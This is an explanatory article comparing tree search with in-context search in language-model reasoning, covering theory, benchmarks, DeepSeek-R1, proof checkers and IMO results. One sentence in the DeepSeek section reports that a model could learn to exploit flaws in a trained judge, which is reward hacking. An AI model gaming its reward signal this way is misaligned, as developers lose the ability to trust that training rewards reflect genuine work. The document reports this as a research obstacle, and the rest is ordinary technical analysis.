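They also analyse reflection that is late by a limited number of steps. This version requires every possible next step to have a probability of at least *γ*, and reflection to move back one step after marking all the relevant continuations. The table uses the same values as before and again leaves out constants and logarithms.

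| Maximum delay of reflection, in steps | Rounds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,140 |
| 1 | 5,200 |
| 2 | 25,000 |
| 3 | 126,000 |
| 5 | 3.1 million |
| 10 | 9.8 billion |

With five options at each point, every extra step of delay makes the search take about five times as much computation. A delay of one or two steps may be acceptable, but if the delay grows with the length of the problem, the computation grows exponentially again.

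Marking a correct step by mistake does less damage, as long as it doesn't happen too often. If reflection wrongly marks each correct step at most twice, the visible total rises from 1,140 to about 2,140 rounds.

The other negative result applies when reflection raises the score of steps that seem right. Suppose it raises the score of 8 × 11 by mistake. With *η* = 1, the probability of that opening rises from 60% to 80%, and the probability of the correct opening, 8 − 1, falls from 20% to 10%. Wolf and colleagues prove that raising the score of a wrong step after a correct beginning always lowers the chance of success, as long as the model had some chance of continuing correctly.

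They conclude that eliminating bad steps is safer than reinforcing good ones, because a model can't confirm that a step is right without solving the problem. But the proof covers only cases where the model reinforces a wrong step. Reinforcing a correct step would help, so whether reinforcement is harmful overall depends on how often it is mistaken. Eliminating steps has a similar weakness, since showing that a valid step leads nowhere can also require solving much of the problem.

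### Tests on real models

Wolf and colleagues tested reflection by inserting one mistake into a chain of arithmetic or the solution of an equation. Every later calculation was correct but carried the error forward. They asked Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, a small language model, to find the earliest wrong step. Its answer was often the exact step, and in a minority of cases a later one.

This supports the assumption that models can find early errors, but only for wrong calculations, which are easy to detect because a reader can check each line alone. In a search, the first wrong step is often a correct calculation or a reasonable idea that leads to a dead end. A harder test would give the model such dead ends and ask where it should have turned back.

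For the AIME 2025 test, Wolf and colleagues used the 1.5-billion-parameter model from the table of loops. They cut its chains of thought about every 1,000 tokens and made the model answer immediately, 100 times from each cut. The share of correct answers showed how close the model was to a solution at that point. In chains that ended in a correct answer, this share generally rose towards 100% in several steps, with occasional drops. In unsuccessful chains, it fluctuated but stayed low.

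The rise is weak evidence for the theory. The researchers had selected those chains because they ended correctly, so the share had to be high by the end, whatever process produced the answer. The changes between self-corrections are more informative. Wolf and colleagues cut the successful chains at phrases such as "Wait" and compared the share of correct answers from one cut to the next. Most changes were small, some were negative, and a few were large gains. The 7-billion-parameter model gave similar results, with more large gains.

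In another experiment, the model answered, reflected and answered again in separate rounds. In some cases, the share of correct answers rose from below 5% to nearly 100% within a few rounds, but in others it stayed the same or fell. So reflection can make a large difference, but the model may also have used the reflection tokens to continue solving the problem. The experiment can't separate the effect of this extra work from the effect of finding a fault.

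Results on artificial trees matched the theory more closely. A program generated trees with three options at each point, supplied the reflections and applied the update rule. As the trees got deeper, the number of independent attempts needed grew exponentially, while the number of rounds needed with early reflection grew much more slowly. With late reflection, the number of rounds also grew exponentially. This confirms the mathematics, but it isn't evidence about language models, because the program, not a model, supplied the reflections.

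### Deleting failures instead of keeping them

The theory builds on *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2025), with which it shares an author. That paper describes the Diligent Learner, a depth-first tree search in which the model itself decides when to give up on a branch and how far to go back. After each return, the model's context contains only the path from the problem to the point where it resumes, without the failed branch.

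They illustrate this with a proof that *a*² + *b*² = 6*c*² has no solution in positive whole numbers without common factors. The search first compares the sizes of the three numbers, gets stuck, and returns to the start. It then tries remainders after division by 2, which also fails. This time it goes back only to the choice of divisor and tries 3. A square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 after division by 3, and *a* and *b* can't both be divisible by 3, so the left side leaves 1 or 2. The right side leaves 0, so the two sides can't be equal.

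The method requires the model to propose a correct next step with at least some fixed probability *γ* and, once a failed path is long enough, to determine where it left the correct one. Going back too short a distance increases the computation by only a constant factor, as long as it doesn't happen too often. Going back too far is worse because it discards correct steps, so it must be rare.

One of their constructed problems shows why it matters how far back the model goes after a failure. The problem is a row of courses, each with two lanes, only one of which ends at an exit. The model has to guess which lane to start in. After that, the best move at each point is obvious, but whether the lane is the right one becomes clear only at the end. With 30 courses in a row, an attempt without backtracking has about a one-in-a-billion chance of success. A model that returns to the start of the current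 course after each failure needs two tries per course on average, or 60 in total.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that existing methods can need exponential time on problems like this. The version of MCTS they consider evaluates a state by completing solutions from it, and nearly all of those completions fail. On a similar problem, the depth-first version of Tree of Thoughts is too slow because it backtracks only one step at a time. However, the Diligent Learner in this comparison is trained to recognise where it went wrong, while MCTS has no equivalent. A value function that recognised the wrong lane at the end of each course would remove much of the difficulty for MCTS.

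Their result also has explicit constants. With probability at least 1 − 4*δ*, the search succeeds after at most (*B* − 1) × (*D* − 1) dead ends. *D* is a depth limit just above the length of the longest correct solution, and *B* is log(*D*/*δ*)/*γ*, rounded up. The table compares this bound with Wolf and colleagues' full guarantee for the 30-step problem, with a 95% chance of success and the other values unchanged.

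| Chance of a correct next step (*γ*) | Failures deleted | Failures kept in context |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,209 dead ends | 21,000 rounds |
| 0.001 | 243,000 dead ends | 26,000 rounds |

Keeping a record of failed steps in the context helps most when the correct step is unlikely. Without one, the model assigns the same probabilities each time it returns to a point, so it may propose the same bad step hundreds of times. When failed steps are marked, each failure makes the next attempt more likely to be right. This advantage depends on *W* being small. If there were a thousand equally likely options instead of five, the model would have to mark nearly all of them.

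The two columns assume different levels of accuracy, so comparing them directly isn't fair. At *γ* = 0.2, the Diligent Learner's guarantee allows the model to go back to the wrong point only about once in 25,600 cases, although it tolerates more errors in which the model doesn't go back far enough. Wolf and colleagues require reflection to identify the first wrong step only 30% of the time. Both columns are also upper bounds, and the second is probably looser.

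Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua advise against keeping the whole search in context because of *distribution drift*, a mismatch between what a model sees in use and what it saw in training. A context full of the model's own failures may look unlike anything it has trained on. Keeping failures also risks loops like those on AIME 2025. Length is another risk, since at 1,000 tokens a round, even 1,140 rounds would need a context of more than a million tokens.

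Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua report no experiments with the Diligent Learner, and they say its assumptions still need testing on real data. The circuit task of Koplow and colleagues tests one of these assumptions. A falling *γ* would be a bigger problem for the Diligent Learner than in the theory of Wolf and colleagues, because the number of dead ends grows with 1/*γ* rather than with log(1/*γ*).

### One long chain against many short ones

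*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) found an exponential gap without assuming that the model can reflect. It studied a puzzle in which the model gets a shuffled list of links between numbered points in a graph and has to say which of two targets is connected to a starting point. The graph has two separate parts with the same shape, and exactly one target is in the same part as the start, so random guessing is right half the time.

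Their most general result compares one long chain of thought with a vote among many very short ones. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of operations in sequence for each token. A chain whose length doesn't grow with the puzzle can therefore solve only problems that a shallow circuit can. Counting votes is also a shallow operation, so a vote among many such chains has the same limitation. Theorists widely believe, but have not proved, that shallow circuits of this kind can't decide whether two points in a graph are connected. A long chain can do so by working outwards from one of the points, a few links at a time.

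If that belief is correct, a vote among any polynomial number of very short chains does hardly better than a coin flip on large graphs. The number of short chains would therefore have to grow faster than any polynomial, which is a slightly weaker claim than exponential growth. The result also covers only chains of fixed length.

For longer chains, Mirtaheri and colleagues use a simplified model in which each step of reasoning reveals the neighbours of one point. In the simplest case, the graph is two separate lines of points, with the start and the targets at their ends. With lines of length 30, 29 steps are always enough, but an attempt with 14 or fewer steps is right exactly half the time, and so is a vote among any number of such attempts.

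The exponential gap comes from a graph with a series of forks. At each fork, one path to the next fork is twice as long as the other, and nothing shows which is shorter. An attempt with a small budget reaches the end only if it takes the short path at most of the forks, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially with the number of forks. An attempt with a larger budget can reach the end despite the wrong turns.

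According to the theorem, when there are 300 forks, some method succeeds at least 99.7% of the time with a budget of 2.4 times the length of the shortest route. With half that budget, or 1.2 times the shortest route, no method can beat a coin flip by more than about 0.012 percentage points. A majority vote would need at least 3 million of these shorter attempts to be right two-thirds of the time. Doubling the length of one chain therefore improves accuracy more here than taking a majority vote over 3 million independent shorter chains.

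These figures assume that a chain of thought explores a graph one neighbourhood at a time, which Mirtaheri and colleagues support with earlier research but don't prove. Their experimental results are consistent with the figures. They trained small transformers on the task and tested a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. For both, over some range of budgets, shortening the chain slightly required many more attempts to keep the same accuracy. When they trained transformers on the task with reinforcement learning, the chains of thought gradually became longer.

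### Tree search with the same error signal

These exponential gaps are mostly between independent attempts and methods that build on earlier work, including tree search. Mirtaheri and colleagues count every method other than independent sampling as sequential, so tree search falls in the same category as a long chain of thought. A program that stored the current point in the graph and called the model for one step at a time could get past the forks just as well.

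The theory of Wolf and colleagues doesn't establish a difference in efficiency between in-context search and tree search either. A program could store the tree, ask the model to mark the wrong step in a failed attempt, count the marks and lower the scores by the same rule. If the model's reflections were equally accurate, the same proof would give the same limit on the number of rounds. The test on artificial trees was in effect such a search, because a program stored the tree and applied the marks. A program could also avoid loops by refusing to resume from a rejected state.

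The theory also leaves out the most promising advantage of a single stream: lessons from one branch can carry over to others. For example, factorising 308 made nearly the whole tree unnecessary. Under the theory's update rule, a failure only lowers the score of one step at one point. To prove that in-context search is exponentially better than tree search, researchers would need a problem where such lessons save exponentially many attempts and where a program couldn't pass them on in a short note.

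Kang and colleagues ran the closest experiment so far, but they didn't measure how the single stream's reduction in steps changes as the puzzles get larger, so their comparison doesn't show whether the gap is exponential.

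## When does a difference in efficiency change which problems can be solved?

A method that needs 100 times as much compute as another can still solve the same problems if it gets that compute. The difference changes which problems it can solve only if the budget runs out before it finds a solution, or if no budget would be enough. So when a search fails, we need to know whether a larger budget would have let it succeed.

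A method may never try a correct solution, however long it runs. Wolf and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the model always gives the correct next steps some minimum probability. In principle, a language model gives every token a probability above zero, but the software that picks the tokens often discards the least likely ones. If every correct solution begins with a discarded token, no number of attempts will succeed, and a tree search that gets its steps from the same model and software will also fail. A search can also run out of steps to explore, as one method in *Beyond Fixed Budgets* did because it merged similar steps.

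Another possibility is that the compute required grows exponentially with problem size for this method but polynomially for another. Enough compute would then still solve any problem, but as problems grow, the exponential method soon needs more than anyone could supply.

Finally, one method may need a fixed multiple of the other's compute at every problem size. The less efficient method then fails on problems slightly too large for its budget.

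A single failed run looks the same in all three cases, so researchers have to vary both the budget and the problem size to tell them apart.

### What a fixed gap is worth

Suppose a search has a branching factor of 5 and no guidance, so that each extra level of depth multiplies the computation required by five. A method that is 100 times as efficient can search log(100)/log(5), or about 2.9, levels deeper with the same computation. One that is a million times as efficient can search about 8.6 levels deeper. If the least efficient method reaches 20 levels, the others reach about 23 and 29.

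Measured gaps between search methods are often much smaller than this. Xiang and colleagues cite a result in which Tree of Thoughts was nearly four times as efficient as parallel sampling on the Game of 24, measured by states visited. With a branching factor of 5, searching one level deeper takes about five times as many states, so a fourfold gain in efficiency isn't enough to add a level.

The same gap matters far more when the computation needed grows slowly with the problem's size. If it grows with the square of the size, a 100-fold gap lets the more efficient method handle problems ten times as large. Even exponential growth can be slow. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time needs only about 1% more attempts for each extra step, so 100 times as many attempts are enough for another 458 steps.

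| How the cost grows | What a 100-fold gap is worth | What a million-fold gap is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Five times as much per extra step | 2.9 more steps | 8.6 more steps |
| Independent attempts, each step right 70% of the time | 12.9 more steps | 38.7 more steps |
| Independent attempts, each step right 99% of the time | 458 more steps | 1,375 more steps |
| With the square of the size | 10 times the size | 1,000 times the size |
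| In proportion to the size | 100 times the size | 1,000,000 times the size |

The rows for independent attempts count attempts and ignore the fact that longer solutions take more tokens.

If one method needs 5ᵈ units of compute to search to depth *d* and another needs *d*², the gap between the depths they can reach depends on how much compute is available. With a million units, the exponential method reaches 8.6 levels and the other reaches 1,000. With 100 million units, they reach 11.4 and 10,000. The exponential method can still be better on small problems. If the other method needs 1,000 × *d*² units, for example, the exponential method uses less compute up to six levels.

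The effect on a benchmark score also depends on which problems the benchmark contains. Suppose it has ten problems at each depth from 1 to 30. Searching three levels deeper then solves 30 more problems, which raises the score by 10 percentage points. If all 300 problems had depths between 21 and 23, the same three levels could raise the score from 0% to 100%. A sudden jump in a score is therefore weak evidence that a method can now solve a new kind of problem.

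### What a chain of thought can compute

Computer scientists have proved some limits on what transformers can compute, whatever a model has learned. They study which functions a transformer could compute with the best possible weights as the input gets longer.

Without a chain of thought, a transformer can do only as many operations in a row as its layers allow. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results place the problems such transformers can solve within TC⁰, the class of problems that very shallow, highly parallel circuits can solve. Multiplying, dividing and sorting numbers are all in TC⁰. Tracking the order of five cups through a long series of swaps is probably not, because each swap acts on the result of the one before. As with the graph puzzle of Mirtaheri and colleagues, theorists believe this but haven't proved it.

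A chain of thought removes this limit because the model can read its earlier tokens and continue from them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that the number of operations a model can do in a row can then grow with the number of tokens it writes, rather than being fixed by its layers. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) credits this line of work with showing that a two-layer transformer can compute any circuit of polynomial size, given polynomially many tokens.

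In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the length of a chain of thought affects which problems a transformer can solve. The table combines their results with those in the survey.

| Length of the chain of thought, for an input of *n* tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Nothing that needs more than a tiny working memory |
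| Proportional to *n* | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise, but nothing that needs much more memory than the input takes up |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything that any computer can compute |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, log *n* is only about 10, so a very short chain adds little. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that many sequential reasoning problems may need a chain at least as long as the input. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that even a small increase in the number of steps makes some new problems solvable. Such theorems usually rely on problems designed for the proof, but other researchers have also calculated the minimum chain length for various natural problems.

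*Rethinking the Unsolvable* (Xia, Luo and colleagues, 2025) goes through Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that transformers with polynomially long chains of thought can solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. In one direction of the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read a cell of the tape, the transformer uses attention to look up the latest token that records a write to that cell. It then works out the machine's next step and outputs it as the next token.

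An ordinary computer can also run the transformer. For an input of *n* tokens and a chain of *t* tokens, this takes time that grows roughly as *n*² + *t*². If *t* is polynomial in *n*, the total time is too, so the transformer can't solve any problem outside P with a chain of that length.

These results make a fundamental difference between tree search and in-context search unlikely. A tree search that makes polynomially many calls to a model takes polynomial time. If it makes no random choices, some transformer could carry out the whole search, including the work of the outside program, in a single stream of polynomial length. That stream might be much longer than the original search, so the theorem doesn't rule out a large gap in efficiency.

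The theorem also guarantees only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their positive results don't directly imply that a transformer can learn to use its intermediate steps effectively. For example, in Saparov and colleagues' graph experiments, training failed more often as the graphs grew. Merrill and Sabharwal's negative results do apply to trained models, since a model can't learn to compute something that no choice of weights allows.

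The classes describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. Any finite list of problems is in the smallest class, because a large enough circuit could store the answers. A score on a fixed set of problems therefore can't show which class a model has reached.

### The context window as memory

In the proof, the chain of thought serves as the machine's tape, but the transformer can only add to it. If the machine overwrites one cell a million times, the transformer writes a million tokens, even though only the last is still relevant. A context window therefore limits both the model's memory and the number of steps it can run.

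With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most 16.6 bits, so a window of 128,000 tokens can hold about 2.1 million bits, or 266 kilobytes. The weights hold far more, but they don't change while the model answers. If each attempt takes 1,000 tokens, the window is full after 128 attempts.

Many searches need far less memory than time. The earlier tree, with 30 levels and five options at each point, has about 9 × 10²⁰ complete paths, but a depth-first search needs to remember only its current path and the options it has tried along that path, at most 150 entries. Countdown with five numbers has 46,080 possible sequences, but each is only four steps long. Gandhi and colleagues' model could not write out the longest of these searches because it had to keep everything it had written in its context.

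A structured tree search keeps the tree outside the model's context, so the tree can grow larger than the context window. It might therefore solve a problem that needs a longer search than the window can hold. A plain stream with the same model can't solve that problem, whatever the budget, if it must end when its window is full.

The difference disappears if the model can delete old text. *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to mark the working for a subproblem when it has finished with it. A simple program then removes the working and keeps the result. The researchers prove that a transformer of this type can imitate any Turing machine with a context about as large as the memory the machine uses, instead of one as long as its running time. A model with 25 million parameters and a window of 2,048 tokens solved 97% of the Einstein's puzzles in their test. (In these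 logic puzzles, the solver has to work out facts such as who owns the fish from a list of clues.)

Deleting text removes the limit on how long a model can work, but it doesn't remove the limit on memory or make the search faster. A depth-first search of the 30-level tree would fit easily in a small window, but it could still take 9 × 10²⁰ attempts. Deletion may also increase the number of attempts if the model removes something the search still needs. Without a record that an option failed, the model may try it again, and a summary can omit the detail that would have ruled out a whole branch. The chunked reasoning in *The Markovian Thinker* has the same drawback.

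### Can a prompt make new problems solvable?

Xia and colleagues make a stronger claim for in-context search, that adding examples of how to search to the prompt extends the class of problems a language model can solve. They argue that many tests underestimate models because the prompts contain no such examples.

The experiments used four tasks, with 100 problems from the hardest level of each. In Trip Planning, the model has to put a list of cities in order, given the length of each stay, some fixed dates and the available direct flights. Meeting Planning is also a scheduling task. In Vertex Cover, the model chooses points in a network so that every link touches at least one of them. In 3-Dimensional Matching, it chooses triples of items that don't overlap.

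The researchers compared three kinds of prompt. A direct prompt contained a few problems with their solutions. The second kind contained a worked example that went straight to the solution, and the third contained a worked example of depth-first search, including the dead ends and the reason for rejecting each one. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B because a user can turn thinking on or off in both. The table shows how many of the 100 problems each model solved with thinking turned on.

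| | Direct prompt | Example without dead ends | Example of depth-first search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip Planning, Claude 3.7 | 4 | 26 | 40 |
| Trip Planning, Qwen3 | 0 | 24 | 30 |
| Meeting Planning, Claude 3.7 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Meeting Planning, Qwen3 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Vertex Cover, Claude 3.7 | 2 | 21 | 31 |
| 3-Dimensional Matching, Claude 3.7 | 1 | 2 | 15 |

Qwen3 solved at most two problems on either of the last two tasks with any prompt.

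The increase from 4 to 40 is far too large to be chance, and the weights were the same throughout, so a model's failure with one prompt is poor evidence that it can't solve the problem. Thinking was also essential. Without it, Claude 3.7 solved only three Trip Planning problems, even with the search example.

It is less clear that the examples worked by teaching the model to search. On Trip Planning, most of the increase came from the example without dead ends. Adding dead ends raised Claude's score by another 14 problems and Qwen3's by 6. If the scores were independent samples, these differences would be about 2.1 and 1.0 standard errors, so the first is suggestive and the second could easily be chance. The evidence that dead ends help is stronger on 3-Dimensional Matching, where Claude's score rose from 2 to 15.

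The worked examples also explained the task better than the direct prompt did, which may account for some of the improvement. They stated that the last day in one city is also the first day in the next, and they listed the constraints in an organised form. Testing examples that did this without showing how to find the solution would help separate the two effects.

Producing a correct plan doesn't necessarily require much search either. One of the researchers' problems has ten cities, and so 3,628,800 possible orders. But Florence has flights only to and from Prague, and the trip must start in Dubrovnik, so it must end with Prague and then Florence. The fixed dates put Vilnius straight after Berlin, and the only other flight from Vilnius goes to Oslo. The remaining flights and dates leave only one order that works. A model that uses these constraints can skip nearly the whole tree, as in the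 308 puzzle.

The study's comparison with parallel sampling used only three attempts per problem. With the search example and no thinking, Claude's score rose from 3 with one attempt to 9 with three. We'd expect this if the model had a 3% chance on every problem and the researchers counted a problem as solved when any attempt was right. If so, 17 attempts would solve about 40 problems, as many as thinking did. The chance probably varies between problems, so matching thinking would take more attempts. But the comparison can't show that parallel sampling couldn't solve these problems, particularly since it didn't match the number of tokens. The study also didn't test tree search, so it can't show whether in-context search or tree search can solve more.

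### Short solutions and long searches

Xia and colleagues support their claim with a theorem about NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Many of these problems seem to need exponential time to solve, though nobody has proved this. According to the theorem, a transformer that answers directly from a polynomially long chain of thought can solve the problems in P, while one whose prompt contains search examples can solve those in NP.

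The difference comes from how the theorem measures length. For an ordinary chain of thought, length includes every token. With search examples, it includes only the tokens on the path that leads to the solution, not those in failed branches. The researchers acknowledge this and add that finding this path may take exponentially many tokens.

In the 30-level tree, the path to the solution has 30 steps, but an exhaustive search may have to try 9 × 10²⁰ paths. The theorem's count includes only those 30 steps. By that measure, random guessing can also solve every problem in NP, because a correct guess is short and easy to check.

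If we count every token, the theorem of Merrill and Sabharwal applies whatever the prompt contains. A prompt is only part of the input, so a chain of polynomial length still can't solve anything outside P. Search examples in the prompt can make a particular model much more likely to find a solution, but they don't extend the class of problems that such chains can solve.

A related theorem in the same paper has a similar weakness. It bases a model's computing power on its essential steps, leaving out redundant text and self-corrections. But self-corrections are a large part of in-context search, so this measure leaves out much of the computation that the search uses.

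The paper also claims that thinking can extend the class of solvable problems again by making the chain exponentially long. That would hold for a model with unlimited context, but not for one that has to stop at the end of a fixed window. For problems of practical size, success depends on how often the model guesses well early in the search. Only the experiments, not the theorems, provide some evidence on this.

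### Do trained models solve anything new?

A more direct test is whether a model can solve problems that the search programs it learned from couldn't. Gandhi and colleagues collected 10,000 Countdown puzzles from the training set that none of their 12 search programs had solved. According to Xiang and colleagues, the model trained on written-out searches solved about 1% of these, and refining it with rewards raised this to as much as 4%, or about 400 puzzles.

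This shows that a model can go beyond the programs it learned from, but not that tree search couldn't solve the puzzles. The 12 programs used rough rules and discarded most branches. A program that kept every branch could solve any four-number puzzle by checking only 1,152 sequences, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

Gandhi and colleagues also report that refined models solved about 36% of another 10,000 puzzles. These puzzles were left unsolved when the researchers generated the training data, but some of the 12 programs might have been able to solve them. The 4% result is better evidence of a new ability because it covers only puzzles that none of the programs could solve.

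Xiang and colleagues called the effect weak even in this limited setting, and they found the same uncertainty in larger models. In one coding experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved within 100 attempts by only about 5%. The trained model had also nearly stopped improving with further attempts, while the original was still getting better. DeepSeek's results for R1 were similar in one respect. R1 was more efficient than a majority vote over many answers when the token budget was small, but a large enough vote could overtake it by using more tokens.

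In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues tested this more widely by comparing models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models usually solved more with many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that it narrows the range of solutions the model tries. The small Countdown models of Qin and colleagues showed a similar pattern, since reinforcement learning made their independent attempts too similar to each other.

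A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by guessing. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. But Yue and colleagues read some of the successful chains of thought and found valid reasoning among them. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests.

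*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion. Researchers at NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the original had failed to solve in every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the original had been weakest. On some mathematics tasks where the original was already strong, the trained model did no better than the original, or did worse, when both were given many attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. The effect seems to depend on the task and the length of training, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

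Reinforcement learning can narrow a model's search or improve it, depending on whether the training gives the model a chance to recover from failure. In the experiments on code that Xiang and colleagues describe, a model trained to answer in a single attempt did worse than the original model when both had many attempts at new problems. Models trained with up to three attempts in one context, with feedback between attempts, made better use of extra attempts than the original did, even when given more than three.

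None of these experiments can show that the original model had no chance of solving a problem. If it fails 100 times in a row, its chance per attempt could still be as high as 3%, and after 1,000 failures, as high as 0.3%. Training that raises the chance from one in a million to one in two would look like a new ability in any test of practical size, but it could equally be described as a 500,000-fold gain in efficiency.

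Wolf and colleagues' theory shows how both descriptions could be right. They cite Yue and colleagues to support the view that success depends on the original model. But in the 30-level tree, an original model with no preference among the options would need about 9 × 10²⁰ attempts, while one trained to trace failures back to the first wrong step might need only thousands. The trained model would use only steps the original could already propose, but it would solve problems the original would never solve in practice.

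To test this, researchers could make the problems longer and count how many attempts each model needs. If the ratio between the two counts stays constant, training has brought a fixed gain in efficiency, which the original model could match with a proportionally larger budget. If the original model's attempts grow exponentially with length and the trained model's grow only polynomially, no fixed increase in budget would let the original keep up. Most studies report pass rates at a single level of difficulty, which can't distinguish between these two outcomes.

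## Which kind of search do the strongest systems use?

The strongest systems whose designs are public mostly search within streams of text. They use structured tree search mainly where a program can check each step exactly. Most also have some structure around the model, such as several streams at once, a proof checker, or a way to keep notes when the context window fills up.

These systems show which kind of search developers chose when they wanted the best possible result. The small-model comparisons tried to isolate the effect of search, but these results can't, because the systems also differ in size, training and compute.

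### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, lists MCTS among the company's unsuccessful attempts. The attempt was inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which mastered Go and chess by combining MCTS with a trained value function. DeepSeek had its language model mark off reasoning steps so that a program could branch between them. It then used MCTS to search for answers to questions, and trained both the language model and the value function on the results. The improved models were supposed to search better and produce better training data, which would improve them further.

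One obstacle was the number of possible continuations. White has 20 legal first moves in chess, and a program can list them all. A language model chooses each token from about 100,000. Even if only two were plausible at each point, there would be about a million ways to write a step of 20 tokens. DeepSeek therefore limited the number of continuations from each state, but the search could then be left with only poor ones to choose from. If the model proposes the right idea one time in ten and the limit is four proposals, the right idea is among them only 34% of the time. A solution that needs three such ideas in a row is reachable about 4% of the time.

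The other obstacle was the value function. DeepSeek struggled to train one that could judge steps finely enough for the cycle to continue. The company had similar trouble rewarding individual steps in reinforcement learning. It was hard to define where a step begins and ends, or to tell whether an unfinished argument was right. The language model could also learn to exploit flaws in a trained judge.

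A chess program must also judge unfinished games, but it has better material to learn from. It can play millions of games against itself, the rules determine who won, and the board shows nearly everything that matters about a position. A half-written proof, by contrast, can look promising even if it depends on a false claim two pages earlier.

DeepSeek failed to make MCTS work in training, but it reports that the method can improve a model's answers if a value function is already available. It also warns that its failures don't show that the approach can't work. R1 also benefits from structure outside its chain of thought. On the 2024 AIME, it solved 79.8% of the problems with one answer each and 86.7% with a majority vote. But voting was a poor replacement for in-context search. A vote among 64 answers raised the score of GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

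*DeepSearch* (2025) later built MCTS into the reinforcement learning of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers report that the model averaged 62.95% on a set of mathematics benchmarks, the best result for its size, and that they used 5.7 times fewer GPU hours. So tree search can help with training, at least on a small scale. R1 is more than 400 times larger, and the result doesn't show that DeepSeek's version would have worked at that size.

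### How a proof checker helps tree search

Lean is a formal language for writing proofs that a program can check. At each point in a proof, Lean lists the goals that remain. A proof step, called a tactic, either fails or replaces a goal with new ones, and the proof is finished when no goals are left. Like the rules of chess, Lean rules out illegal steps at once and identifies a finished proof with certainty. It doesn't determine which legal steps are useful, so a tree search still needs some way to choose among them.

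DeepSeek itself used MCTS in this setting. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2025) combined it with reinforcement learning that used Lean's verification results as the reward.

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which couples a language model with the AlphaZero algorithm. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) presents an open prover that closely follows AlphaProof's search. The model proposes tactics for a goal, Lean runs them immediately, and the program discards those that fail. A value function estimates how many more steps the proof needs, rather than the chance of success. The program uses these estimates to choose which goal to work on next, much as ordinary MCTS does.

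The main difference is that a tactic can produce several goals, all of which need a proof. In a proof by induction, for example, the prover has to show that a statement holds for the first number, and that if it holds for one number it also holds for the next. It can search for the two proofs separately. If each goal has one correct proof among 1,000 candidates, the prover needs at most 2,000 tries. A prover that could judge only complete proofs might need a million, because it would have to get both parts right in the same attempt.

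Lean doesn't stop the model from repeating itself. Kripner and Straka found that in a typical training run, duplicate proposals reduced the number of options at 32% of the states. The program also rejected 18% of otherwise valid tactics because they led back to a goal already on the current path. With a budget of only 16 simulations, forcing the model to vary the first token of its proposals raised the share of problems solved by 2 percentage points.

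### Two years of Olympiad results

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems in July 2024, scoring 28 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five students solved.

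People first translated the problems into formal language. AlphaProof then generated candidate answers and tried to prove or disprove them by searching through proof steps in Lean. The two systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others.

AlphaProof used that time for training as well as search. It wrote variations of the contest problem, searched for proofs of them, and trained on the proofs it found, until it could prove the original. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that this training used only the target problem and its variations, instead of the 80 million general problems from earlier training. This changed the system's weights while it was working on a problem, which plain tree search doesn't do, so AlphaProof's result doesn't show what tree search could have achieved alone.

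A year later, Google entered a version of its reasoning model Gemini with a mode called Deep Think. According to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), it solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. It read the official problems, wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and finished within the contest's time limit. It explored several possible solutions in parallel and combined them before answering.

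An experimental OpenAI model also scored 35 points on the 2025 problems. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that the model worked for two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists graded its proofs, while the contest's own coordinators graded Google's. According to The Decoder, OpenAI described it as a general-purpose reasoning model that used a lot of inference compute.

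Much besides the search method changed between the two contests, so the results are weak evidence that in-context search overtook tree search within a year. Google used a newer model and trained it with new reinforcement learning methods on data that included theorem proving. It also gave the model a collection of good solutions and general advice on IMO problems. The contest problems were different too, and the difference in score was equivalent to solving one more problem.

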